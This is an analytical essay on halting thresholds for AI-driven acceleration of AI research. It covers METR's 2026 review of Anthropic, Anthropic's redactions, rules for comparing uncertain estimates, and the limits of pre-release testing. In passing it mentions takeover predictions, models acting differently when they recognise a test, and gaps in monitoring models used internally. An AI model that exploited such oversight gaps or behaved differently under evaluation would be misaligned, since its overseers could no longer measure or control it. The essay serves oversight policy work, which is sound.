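Halving the response time from six months to three helps more than lowering the threshold from 2x to 1.5x. Six months is realistic for a developer that has not prepared. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic finished training its three newest internal models in July, August–September and September–October, so waiting for three new models to confirm a change of slope could take another three months. That would leave only a couple of weeks of the six months to decide and stop the work.

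The doubling time is harder to estimate. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If the pace climbed smoothly from 1x and averaged 1.9x over the year, it ended at about 3.2x and doubled every seven months. If it instead jumped to 1.9x at the start and stayed there, it wasn't doubling. METR's central estimate of the pace in October 2026 is about 2x, but METR would not be surprised by 3x, so a six-month doubling time is a cautious assumption.

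Workers outside Anthropic report a slower change. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027. At the growth rate from March 2025 to March 2026, the multiplier doubles in about 19 months. But these estimates describe individual productivity, which can rise at a different rate from AI progress.

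Over six months, cutting *d* from 12 months to three less than doubles the progress a developer lets through. Starting from 2x, the developer lets through 12 months of progress at the former pace if there is no further acceleration, 14 if *d* is 12 months, and 26 if *d* is three.

The formula can also give the threshold a developer should set, based on how much progress it can tolerate. If the limit is 12 months of progress at the former rate and *d* is six months, a developer that takes six months to respond needs a threshold of 1.4x, while one that takes three months can use 3.3x. The 1.4x threshold would be very hard to apply. The 95% confidence interval around METR's 1.9x estimate runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, and a proportionally similar interval around 1.4x would start at 1.1x, barely an acceleration. A developer that responds slowly may therefore need a threshold too low to measure reliably.

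The tolerable amount is a judgement about how much stronger a model could get before the developer's security and oversight could no longer handle it. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a six-month response would use up at least half of that time.

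### Fivefold acceleration and the two-month horizon

The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's fivefold threshold estimated that the threshold would take effect after roughly three years' worth of progress. The estimate is based on "several months" meaning six, and on the pace jumping from 1x to 5x and staying there. That gives 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress, which the critique rounded up to three years.

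But this covers only the progress before the threshold takes effect. If OpenAI then took six months to stop, AI would advance by another 30 months' worth of progress at the former pace, for a total of five years' worth. If the pace also kept doubling every six months, the total would be 130 months, or nearly eleven years. That figure is hard to believe, because it requires a pace of 20x, at which a chip shortage would probably be severe. Even the five-year total is five times what a 2x threshold would allow with a six-month response and no further acceleration.

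The critique proposed halting instead when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. This would avoid waiting for several months of sustained acceleration, but it may not take effect much earlier. Two months of work, about 340 hours, is 4.4 doublings above the lower bound that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. At one doubling every 3.5 months, the pace discussed in *METR Time Horizons*, models would reach that level in the summer of 2027. The critique expected it to take about two years from May 2026, which fits better if "two months" means calendar time, about 1,460 hours. A working threshold would have to specify whether it counts working hours or calendar hours.

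Starting from METR's 2x in October 2026, the acceleration would reach 3.4x by the summer of 2027 if it doubled every 12 months, and 5.7x if it doubled every six. On the faster assumption, the proposed replacement would take effect at about the same level of acceleration as the threshold it was meant to improve on.

The threshold could also take effect much later. *METR Time Horizons* raises the possibility that the 3.5-month doubling is temporary and will slow significantly in 2026–27. If doubling took seven months, models would not reach 340 hours until late 2028, even if Anthropic's own research had sped up severalfold by then.

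METR would also need much longer tasks. It enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, but the longest task takes a person 30 hours, according to Todd. In The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the tasks the model completes half the time are nearly eleven times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. At that ratio, a model that succeeds half the time on two-month projects would reach 80% only on projects of about 32 hours. Such a model could do much research under supervision, but a developer would be unwise to leave it alone for two months. The two-month horizon is therefore better suited to a warning, if METR can build the tasks to measure it.

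### The cost of a number that is too low

A low threshold can stop work that was never dangerous. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. A rule that halted development at twice the earlier pace, whatever the cause, might have taken effect then, about a year before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. AI was doing little of the research at that point, so a low threshold is defensible only if the rule also requires the developer to find that AI is a major cause of the speedup.

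A mistaken halt can set a developer back significantly in a close race. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If development moves at twice its old pace, a company that stops for six weeks loses what used to be three months of progress. A needless halt of six months could use up the whole American lead over China.

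A halt would have downsides for the public too. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional of slower progress in medicine and of trade-offs with economic growth and national security. His argument is strongest against a permanent ban. A halt that ends once the developer has shown adequate safeguards delays these benefits, but the delay grows if the threshold is so low that the developer keeps crossing it.

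### A warning level below the halting level

A second, lower threshold would require the developer to prepare for a halt without yet stopping. The developer would measure every internal model as soon as training ends, give outside reviewers access, and decide which jobs would stop and who would stop them.

If these preparations cut the response time from six months to two, a halting threshold of 2x would allow 4.5 months' worth of progress at the pre-acceleration pace before development stopped, instead of 17. Lowering the threshold could not achieve this, because a six-month response allows six months of progress even without acceleration.

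The warning has to come early enough for the developer to prepare. A warning set at an acceleration of 1.5x would leave only two and a half months before 2x if the pace doubled every six months, and five months if it doubled every 12. Confirming that acceleration has passed 1.5x also takes time, so the warning might come at the same time as the halt.

Forecasts have not been a reliable alternative. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

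The warning should therefore depend on measures that change before the pace does. One candidate is the gain in research productivity per index point, with the warning set at perhaps 10%, below the 15% at which Cunningham and colleagues expect the acceleration to sustain itself. Another, proposed by Chan and colleagues, is the share of a developer's research budget that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A warning tied to that share would have required OpenAI to start preparing by the summer, whether or not its models had begun to improve faster.

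## Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold in 2026

The first real test of such a threshold came at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Under the policy that took effect in July, the company crosses its threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate previously sustained and AI is a plausible cause. Crossing it does not require the company to stop. But by then Anthropic plans to have security that could keep out the world's best-resourced hackers and to monitor everything inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of a podcast from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

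In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the company's internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating its research.

### What METR saw

The public findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR records of efficiency gains in its algorithms, data and chips, the amount of computing used for training, spending on running agents, staff numbers, and which staff had produced which advances. METR also saw counts of code changes, surveys of individual teams, documents on research that agents had done autonomously, and forecasts for a future model. It interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of preset topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.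 Anthropic also withheld relevant information in a few cases.

Scores can show that models improved faster, but an assessor needs the other records to work out why. METR relied on Anthropic for help interpreting them, and worked most closely with two of the company's researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know as much as anyone at Anthropic about measuring the company's acceleration. ETV Bharat reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although the companies it works with let it use their models for free.

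Most of the METR staff on the project now think that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, though they still disagree among themselves. METR did not expect a doubling at first. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power. Some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

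### How unreleased models raised the estimate

METR's main published measure is the slope of Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the slope has been 1.9 times what it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler comparison from the report, that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

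Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's. It estimated at least 1.5x in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and 1.7x in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its estimate was higher because it also counted new models that Anthropic had not launched. Three of these finished training between July and October, and all three were better than any model the public had seen.

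The change from 1.7x to 1.9x is small. If the old trend was about 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic calculated in the spring, the change amounts to less than three points a year. The three new models matter more because they also fall on the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. As thezvi points out, someone could argue that with only the released models.

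METR repeated the analysis using other statistical methods, using other sets of benchmarks, and leaving out some models. According to Rodriguez, almost every version still gave around 2x.

METR's overall estimate is also about 2x, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical error in fitting lines to index scores. The range is METR's judgement and has no stated probability. It also draws on non-public evidence and allows for the possibility that the index is misleading.

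METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Besides its concerns about easily verified tasks and a slow baseline, METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world effects were growing.

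### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with high uncertainty. Its published reasoning mostly consists of ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

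The timing also fits, because the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Staff described how this had changed their work. One credited AI with some very promising research directions, because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

This evidence is stronger for AI being the main cause than for the 80% figure. Ruling out other causes works only if the list is complete, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure.

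On the simplest reading, 80% of a 1.9x acceleration means 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7x, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2x. If a policy required AI alone to double the pace, the total acceleration would have to reach 2.25x with the same 80% share. Anthropic's policy requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI, and a share well below 80% might meet that requirement.

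Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, has calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. For example, if algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

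Finding better algorithms takes computing for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If both matter equally and the computing grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

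Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12x, in the Slack polls that METR treated as very weak evidence. They put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. Cotra notes that the polls match her estimate surprisingly well, but her estimate can't confirm that AI doubled the pace, because she assumed the doubling to calculate it.

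METR's Thomas Kwa had earlier estimated a productivity gain of only about 2.5x from the code that Anthropic's staff merged in the spring. That gain would give an acceleration of about 1.7x under the rule he cites for converting researchers' speed into overall progress. The newer internal models may have raised the gain since then, but outsiders have no reliable way to check.

AI did all this mainly as an assistant. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understands that AI can't yet make major contributions to the core stages of training entirely on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. If METR is right that the pace doubled, it did so well before full automation, and a threshold set at full automation would not have been crossed.

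METR's finding that it saw no bottleneck in the next 12 months is less certain, because METR changed its view several times as it received more information.

### Doubts about the doubling

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, names Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI among the sceptics, both speaking for themselves. Sceptics complained that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. They also said that spending on computing seemed to be driving the growth in Anthropic's capabilities, and was growing even faster than the capabilities were.

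METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of the second complaint, because it does not cover the inference compute that Ball emphasises. More inference compute lets more agents do research, so it is partly how AI speeds up research rather than a rival explanation for the speedup. But Cotra describes the policy as separating acceleration due to AI from acceleration due to "compute or other inputs", and a strict reader could put inference compute in the second category.

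Another difficulty is that METR's baseline differs from the policy's. METR used the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rose by an average of 10 points a year over METR's period but by 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch. A current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the policy's baseline. However, if AI was already speeding up research in the last months of METR's period, leaving those months out would lower the baseline and raise the ratio.

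Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check part of the result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says he came away convinced.

Rodriguez thinks the strongest objection comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once he allows for that jump.

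The figures Anthropic published in the spring give a similar result. At 1.9 times the trend of 13.6 points a year, its models would have gained about 26 points in a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend. If all of that was a one-off gain, the remaining gain of about 20 points amounts to an acceleration of about 1.5x. This check is rough because the spring trend includes some models from after October 2025. METR could still be right that training compute did not grow faster than before, because steady growth can come in large steps.

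Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores were just the part left unredacted. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is some reason to prefer METR's figure to Ord's, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence themselves.

Because the index focuses on easily graded tasks, it could overstate or understate how much AI progress has sped up. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much as the index. But METR points out that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

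### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

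Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions because he said the details could help other developers go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he adds that the details are commercially sensitive, and that speeding up other developers would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, but says it is still assessing the pros and cons.

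This is a good reason to keep research methods from rivals, but a weaker reason to keep them from a public body, which could read the full report in confidence. Thezvi wants Congress to ask for the full report and endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion of a subpoena. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates, without the methods behind them, seem less likely to help another developer go faster.

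Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR writes that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

### Whether the threshold had been crossed

Anthropic's first answer of the autumn came a few days before METR's report, in an amendment to the registration document for its planned stock-market listing. The company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which implied that it had not yet done so.

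Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She divides the policy's text into two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI. She thinks METR's findings meet both conditions.

The word "expect" makes her view easier to defend. A company at 1.9x and still accelerating can reasonably expect to pass 2x with its next models. On that reading, it would cross the threshold before any measurement showed a doubling.

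According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later agreed, stating in a further filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do in response.

Anthropic could have given a clearer warning in August. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from the company's private figures. Anthropic's public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the company was within 2% of its threshold. KSL reports METR's verdict that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

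On 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new steps it was taking on safety and security. By the end of the month the company had its 14-day wait in place and had delayed its next pretraining run. Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger either step, so it is unclear whether it prompted them.

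### Four ways to read one interval

People could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because 2x lies inside both of METR's ranges. A policy needs a rule for comparing an uncertain estimate with a single number. The table applies four such rules to the 2x threshold, leaving aside the problem of the baseline.

| Rule | The developer has crossed if | Index: 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) | Overall judgement: about 2x (1.3–3x) |
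|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The best estimate is at least 2x | No | Yes, if "about 2x" counts as 2x |
| Lower bound | The bottom of the range is at least 2x | No | No |
| Upper bound | The top of the range is at least 2x | Yes | Yes |
| Stated probability | The chance that the true figure is at least 2x reaches a set level | Depends on the level | Depends on the level |

Using a point estimate is simplest, but it leaves out the uncertainty. The index is only 0.1 below 2x, and METR added twice that much by counting the unreleased models.

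The lower-bound rule takes effect only when there is strong evidence that the developer has crossed the threshold. If the interval keeps the same proportions, its lower bound reaches 2x when the best estimate is about 2.5x. The upper-bound rule takes effect earlier, at a best estimate of about 1.4x, because it applies unless there is strong evidence that the developer has not crossed. If the acceleration doubles every six months, the best estimate rises from 1.4x to 2.5x in a little over five months. In that time, AI would advance as much as it would have in about ten months at the former pace.

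The fourth rule uses the whole range, which someone has to convert into a probability. This requires further assumptions because, strictly, a confidence interval shows how reliable a method is over many uses, not how likely each value is in one case. One option is to assume that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9x, and to fit the upper half of a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) to the top of the interval. This gives a probability of about 40% that the figure is at least 2x. Another is to fit one symmetrical bell curve to both ends of the interval, which centres the curve on 2.05x and raises the probability to about 56%. A rule that required a halt at 50% would therefore trigger one under the second method but not the first.

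The level itself should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *F* be the cost of a needless halt, *M* the cost of missing a real crossing, and *p* the probability that the developer has crossed. Halting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a crossing is four times as bad as halting needlessly, the developer should stop when the probability of a crossing reaches 20%, and would have to halt on METR's figures under either calculation. If a needless halt is four times as bad, the stopping level is 80%, and work would continue. If the two errors are equally bad, the level is 50%, and the decision depends on which curve the analyst fitted.

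### Why the rule has to come first

If people choose the rule after seeing the interval, they can pick the one that gives the answer they want. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock offering ever, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the lower bound. Someone who already wanted development to slow down could have insisted on the upper bound. Each could have defended the choice in good faith, since it is reasonable both to demand strong evidence before an expensive halt and to be cautious about a loss of control.

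Anthropic eventually declared that it had crossed its threshold, but crossing it did not require the company to halt. A company would find it harder to make that declaration if it then had to stop training, especially if it could avoid stopping by arguing for a different interpretation of the same data.

The choice of rule also affects a developer's incentive to measure its own progress well. A developer that wants to continue benefits from poor data under the lower-bound rule, because a wider interval has a lower bottom end, and from better data under the upper-bound rule. Suppose better records cut the margins around METR's estimate in half, giving an interval from 1.7x to 2.35x. If the interval kept those proportions, the upper-bound rule would take effect at a best estimate of about 1.6x instead of 1.4x, so letting assessors see more would give the developer some room to continue.

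For the same reason, the rule has to specify in advance which models count. Without the unreleased models, the estimate would have stayed at 1.7x. Assuming an interval of the same proportions, the two calculations would then have given probabilities of about 21% and 29% that Anthropic had reached 2x, compared with 40% and 56% when those models are included. If the rule required a halt at a one-in-three chance of having reached 2x, Anthropic would have had to halt only if the unreleased models counted.

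## What evaluation before release can and cannot detect

METR needed 11 weeks with Anthropic's records to estimate how much the company had accelerated. Developers themselves mostly report on self-improvement when they release a model, and they rely on pre-release evaluation, which tests one finished or nearly finished model to help decide whether to release it. A halting threshold would need little other monitoring if these tests could also detect self-improvement inside a developer.

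### What developers test

Developers collect scores on AI research tasks and answers from their own staff, then write a judgement based on both.

In a task suite, evaluators give the model pieces of research work that a program can score. For example, one Anthropic task is to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, doubling roughly every 12 weeks. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra included similar work.

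Staff surveys can cover work that no program can score, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In the survey of technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x. METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value, so a developer that asked only about speed would probably overestimate the gain in value.

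The written judgement appears in a system card or in a risk report that covers several models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 places the model at the company's High level for self-improvement. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's levels for machine-learning research as "not reached". Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are each about a single model, but they also contain Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration as a company.

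Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a wider scope than a system card, covering unreleased models as well as released ones. Anthropic had Claude review part of the risk assessment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and that a new edition appears every three to six months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but doesn't change its conclusion.

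### How a task suite stops being useful

A task suite is most useful when the model fails, because a model that can't do the easier parts of AI research almost certainly can't accelerate AI research as a whole. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model can, and it gets weaker as ordinary models improve.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could accelerate research dangerously. Models with that ability pass the evaluation suite 95% of the time, and models without it pass 10% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to about 1%. A year later, models without the ability pass 90% of the time, while models with it still pass 95% of the time. If the developer again starts from 20% and the model passes, the chance rises only to 21%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the result.

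Anthropic was close to this position by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. By August, the company's best task-based tests were saturated too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

The training-code task has no maximum score, so it can't saturate in the same way, but high scores on it are hard to interpret. The only human reference point is a skilled researcher's 4x, far below 52x. The score also rose seventeenfold, but according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), in August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. The score can therefore rise a lot without a similar speedup in research, which the task is meant to help detect.

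Developers can write harder tasks, but they have to keep doing it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.5 months, a suite of tasks four times as long as today's models can complete will stay hard enough for about seven months. People also need to attempt the new tasks to measure how hard they are, which takes more time as the tasks get longer.

### METR's review of the February report

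In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

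The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%. Even if every respondent had put it at 45%, Anthropic could have reported that nobody expected the model to meet the threshold.

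The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey was presented to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level. The table with the key question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 at first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of these conversations. It also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the result towards lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote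 that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The other main weakness, which a better survey would not have fixed, was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR replied that research could become massively faster without being fully automated, if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in several fields.

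If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because people outside Anthropic had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. The evidence from outside use exists only after a release, so METR would not have had it if Anthropic had kept the model internal.

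METR began its review on 6 March and gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, more than ten weeks after the company had made its own determination about Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had built a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the findings did not apply. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and adding an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested that Anthropic report changes in its algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on different research inputs, because these could provide earlier warning. This information would come from the company's records and could not be obtained by testing a finished model.

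### METR's review of the August report

The August report directly addressed acceleration before full automation. METR could examine the claims much more closely this time because Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

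These findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is meant to take effect while the risk is still low. But they show that assessing how dangerous current models are can't replace assessing how fast development is moving. A policy that required a halt only when a model posed high risk would not have required one in July, whatever the pace of development.

Anthropic had the relevant measurements and stated publicly that the speedup was below a factor of 2, but its private report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public.

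METR published its view 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, AI developers would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in more than seven months. Two more internal models had finished training by then. A review on this schedule can correct the public record, but it comes too late to inform the decision on whether a model should help build the next one.

### When the test comes after internal use

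A developer that tests a model shortly before release may already have used it for weeks. OpenAI's staff seem to have gained access in late July 2026 to the model that was released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the rate OpenAI reported for mid-August, its research organisation would have run almost 80 agent-workdays per full-time employee in those five weeks, though other models did some of the work. If a test in September had revealed a dangerous ability, OpenAI could have withheld the model from customers, but the code and experimental results the model had produced would already have been part of other projects.

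Anthropic argues in the August report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A test timed to protect customers therefore comes after the use that Anthropic considers more dangerous in this respect has begun.

### Models that never reach a release test

According to SiliconANGLE, the August report revealed that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. System cards are published with releases, so someone who read only system cards would not have known that Model 2 existed. METR also found an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, according to The Indian Express. Leaving out unreleased models also lowers the measured rate of progress.

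Anthropic's risk reports partly close this gap because they cover important unreleased models, including Model 2. But Models 3 and 4 finished training after the period that the August report covered. At that rate, a developer that reports every six months could train at least three models between reports, and each could help build the next before the public heard of any.

### One model and a whole company

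A test measures what a model does under set conditions, and a developer's research agents may work under much more favorable ones. Suppose a model solves a research problem in one attempt out of ten. An evaluator who allows one attempt per problem records a success rate of 10%. If a company runs 50 independent attempts with the same model, it has a 99.5% chance of at least one success, which it can find if it can check the results automatically.

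Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, and can therefore do much more even with the same models. His figure is a loose guess, but no ordinary test reproduces the 30,000 or so agents that Anthropic was running at once in August.

Tests also miss changes in the organisation around the model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. If the share fell by half, oversight might fall behind, but the models' test scores would not change.

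METR had reached a similar view by late 2025. In its progress report for that autumn, METR planned to periodically assess the risk of losing control at each company "as an entity", instead of focusing on one model. The assessments would combine tests of the most advanced models with information requested from the companies, extrapolation and evidence of real-world effects.

### A score without a cause

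Suppose two developers each have a new model that scores 20 points higher on a research suite than its predecessor. One developer used a much larger training run. The other used the same amount of computing as before, but its agents had found a better training method. Only the second case is evidence of self-improvement, and an evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell the two apart.

A model's score shows at most that it could contribute to research, so it is not enough for a threshold with an attribution condition, which requires evidence of an actual contribution. METR could attribute most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI only by ruling out other causes, which required the company's internal records. Scores can also understate a model's capabilities because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

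### What evaluation does well

Despite these limits, pre-release evaluation is probably the best tool for a developer whose models are weak. A suite of research tasks costs far less than an 11-week investigation, and a model's clear failure on it can show that AI is not about to take over the developer's research. If every small laboratory had to admit investigators before its models could do any research, few would accept a halting threshold.

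Public tests are also valuable because outsiders can repeat them on released models, even where private records are more informative. METR's evaluations helped fill the gaps in Anthropic's February argument, and anyone with access to Opus 4.6 could have checked its abilities. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence behind METR's November estimate in the same way.

Saturated tests can serve as a warning. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer measure further gains, eight months before the date of METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. A policy could have required the company to start measuring its whole research effort, with outside reviewers, as soon as the tests stopped ruling anything out. That would have been better than replacing the tests with a survey of 16 people.

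### Moving the tests earlier

Developers can fix the timing problem by testing models before staff use them. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case before large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research capabilities. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, which gives evaluators time for this testing, provided that staff don't use the model for other research in the meantime.

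Testing checkpoints gives still earlier notice. Evaluators would run the suite on saved states at fixed points in a training run, and the developer would pause the run if the score reached a set level. That level would need to be below the actual limit. Suppose the limit is a 50% success rate and the last two weekly checkpoints scored 20% and 35%. Another gain of the same size would bring the next score to 50%, so the developer has to pause at 35% or test more often. An unfinished model may also perform worse than it will with better tools and further training, which is another reason to act early.

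| When the test takes place | What it can detect in time | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A dangerous ability, before customers can use it | Earlier internal use, and models that nobody plans to release |
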